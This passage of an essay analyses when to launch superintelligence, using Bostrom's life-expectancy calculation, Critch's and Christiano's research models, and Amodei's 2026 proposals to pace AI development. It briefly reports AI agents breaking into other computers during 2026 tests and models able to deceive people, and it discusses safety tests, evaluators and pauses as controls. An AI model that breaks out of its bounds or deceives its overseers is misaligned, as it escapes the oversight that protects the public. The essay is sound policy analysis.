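This result requires people who don't exist yet to count as much as people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

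$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{so } x < 97\%.$$

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching, and the calculation assumes that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking that risk, and he points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. The figure also depends on a huge gain in lifespan. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

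People can also wait and launch later, when the risk is lower. Bostrom's assumptions give everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year before the launch. Suppose the risk from launching now is 20%:

1. Waiting a year costs the average person $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{40} \times 1{,}400 = 28$ expected years of life.
2. The person gets about one more year of ordinary life while waiting, so the net cost is 27 years.
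3. Each percentage point off the risk adds 14 years.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 points.

But 1 in 40 is too high for a short delay. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. He also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion. At this rate, a year's delay reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 8 years, and cutting the risk by about half a percentage point makes up for it.

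| Whose interests count | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| A person with a 20% chance of dying this year | 16 points |
| The average person, at Bostrom's death rate | 1.9 points |
| The average person, at today's death rate | 0.5 points |
| All future people | Less than 0.0000001 points |

A healthy 20-year-old who wants only to live as long as possible should wait for any reduction in the risk from launching superintelligence, because her chance of dying this year is already as low as superintelligent medicine would make it. Somebody who is seriously ill is better off with an earlier launch, because they may die waiting. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since they tend to have less time left and less to lose.

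Suppose that a year of diplomacy before release would cut the risk by 1 point. In Critch's model, research that brings release forward by a year eliminates that reduction and adds no reliability. This is bad for future people. It is also bad for the average person alive today at the actual death rate, though not at Bostrom's higher rate. In Christiano's model, the research eliminates only a third of a point of the reduction and adds 3.3 points of reliability, so it lowers the overall risk if each point of reliability cuts the risk by more than a tenth of a point.

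The verdict on Critch's model depends on whether governments would use the year. If they would waste it, the research would help people alive today by bringing cures sooner, and future people would lose almost nothing.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader expected people to cite the paper to support a vague sense that faster is better, although its calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. He is 58, so the calculation gives him more reason to hurry than it gives a 20-year-old, but he is worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

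Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view on its own, and that it might be one group in a "moral parliament". If we simply add up the lives at stake, future people outweigh everyone alive, even if each future person counts a thousandth as much. A moral parliament instead gives each view votes in proportion to how plausible it is, so the interests of people now alive keep some influence over the decision.

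The paper also doesn't show that campaigning against a pause is a good idea. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later ones, exempt military projects, or require such strict enforcement that it leads to a more totalitarian society. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause, making AI improve more suddenly when the pause ends. But these dangers depend heavily on how governments design a pause, which is a reason to study the design beforehand.

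### When a delay does the most good

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then test that system, and perhaps use it to help with the research, instead of working on weaker systems and guessing which methods will carry over. He imagines very fast progress for weeks or months, somewhat slower progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. For many of the risks and rates of progress he considers, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release.

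The plan is risky because it relies on companies or governments stopping when competition is fiercest. If they can't, reaching the planned stopping point sooner only brings the danger forward. The fast stage of safety research might also happen inside a company whose unreleased system can already break into other computers, as agents did during tests in 2026. A pause only on sales would not prevent that.

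Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment, he argues, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models. He thinks one or two extra years of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

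Slowing capability growth has a clear benefit in Christiano's model. If capability grows by 5 points a year instead of 10, release comes after three years instead of two, and reliability at release rises from 80 to 85. This is a larger increase than the 5-point research gain produced. Combining slower growth with the research gain raises reliability to 87.5. In Critch's model, slower capability growth changes neither the release date nor the reliability, but the system is less powerful at release, so it may do less damage.

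Developers also need to know when to end a pause. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three independent tests in a row 0.8% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Research that makes the tests more sensitive could shorten an unnecessary pause or extend one that would otherwise end too soon.

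### How companies used the time in 2026

AI companies' actions in 2026 offer some evidence on whether time gained gets used. Amodei proposed three steps in September. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Employees in the industry also wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders check that they have done so, not that companies halt training.

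Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay the benefits for customers and do less than slowing research to reduce dangers that arise inside the companies.

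By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move over 100 more, including leaders of its capabilities work. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

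This suggests that at least one company makes use of extra time, although the company reported the figures itself and a count of fixed problems doesn't show how serious they were. OpenAI also seems to have fixed many of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in the seven weeks before it released a replacement. A few weeks seem to be enough to fix known faults, but neither case shows what a year would achieve on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

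Six weeks is also far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted. At today's death rate, a six-week worldwide delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut a 20% risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which seems a modest requirement. But if only one company waits, its competitors can carry on, and the main effect may be that one of them deploys first.

Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. He suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The exception is attractive because researchers could use the new model to improve alignment while capabilities work waited, but the two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice. An agent that learns to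 finish long alignment experiments has probably also become better at other long experiments, so a regulator would need a way to tell which work qualifies.

### The research that pacing requires

According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to use the time gained from a slowdown for better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing. An AI company can do all of this itself. These priorities fit the case for putting alignment first, but they also include interpretability, one of Critch's two favourite areas. A slowdown doesn't automatically put anyone to work on coordination among companies and with China, which requires other skills, such as drafting agreements that competition law allows and checking whether another country is keeping its promises.

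Embedded evaluators are the most concrete coordination measure so far. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic since mid-October, and that the voluntary White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports and audits will do much to constrain a company that decides to game them.

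Researchers could help protect trade secrets by adapting the AI inspectors that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed for treaties. Testing them inside an AI company first would be easier than getting two rival governments to agree on a trial. Making companies act on an inspector's unfavourable report is mostly a job for lawmakers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Amodei says that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His voluntary measures are therefore useful mainly for testing what a law could require.

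Governments were less enthusiastic in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States and China have since taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline could not reveal whether either side was secretly training a larger model.

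Others want more than pacing. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would help show whether better treaty verification could change his mind. It could if his main objection is that China would carry on, but not if he mostly objects to losing the benefits.

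His proposed law would let a regulator block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no figures for the thresholds. Alignment researchers could help set those thresholds by showing how much safety developers can already achieve, which is the use Nisan had in mind.
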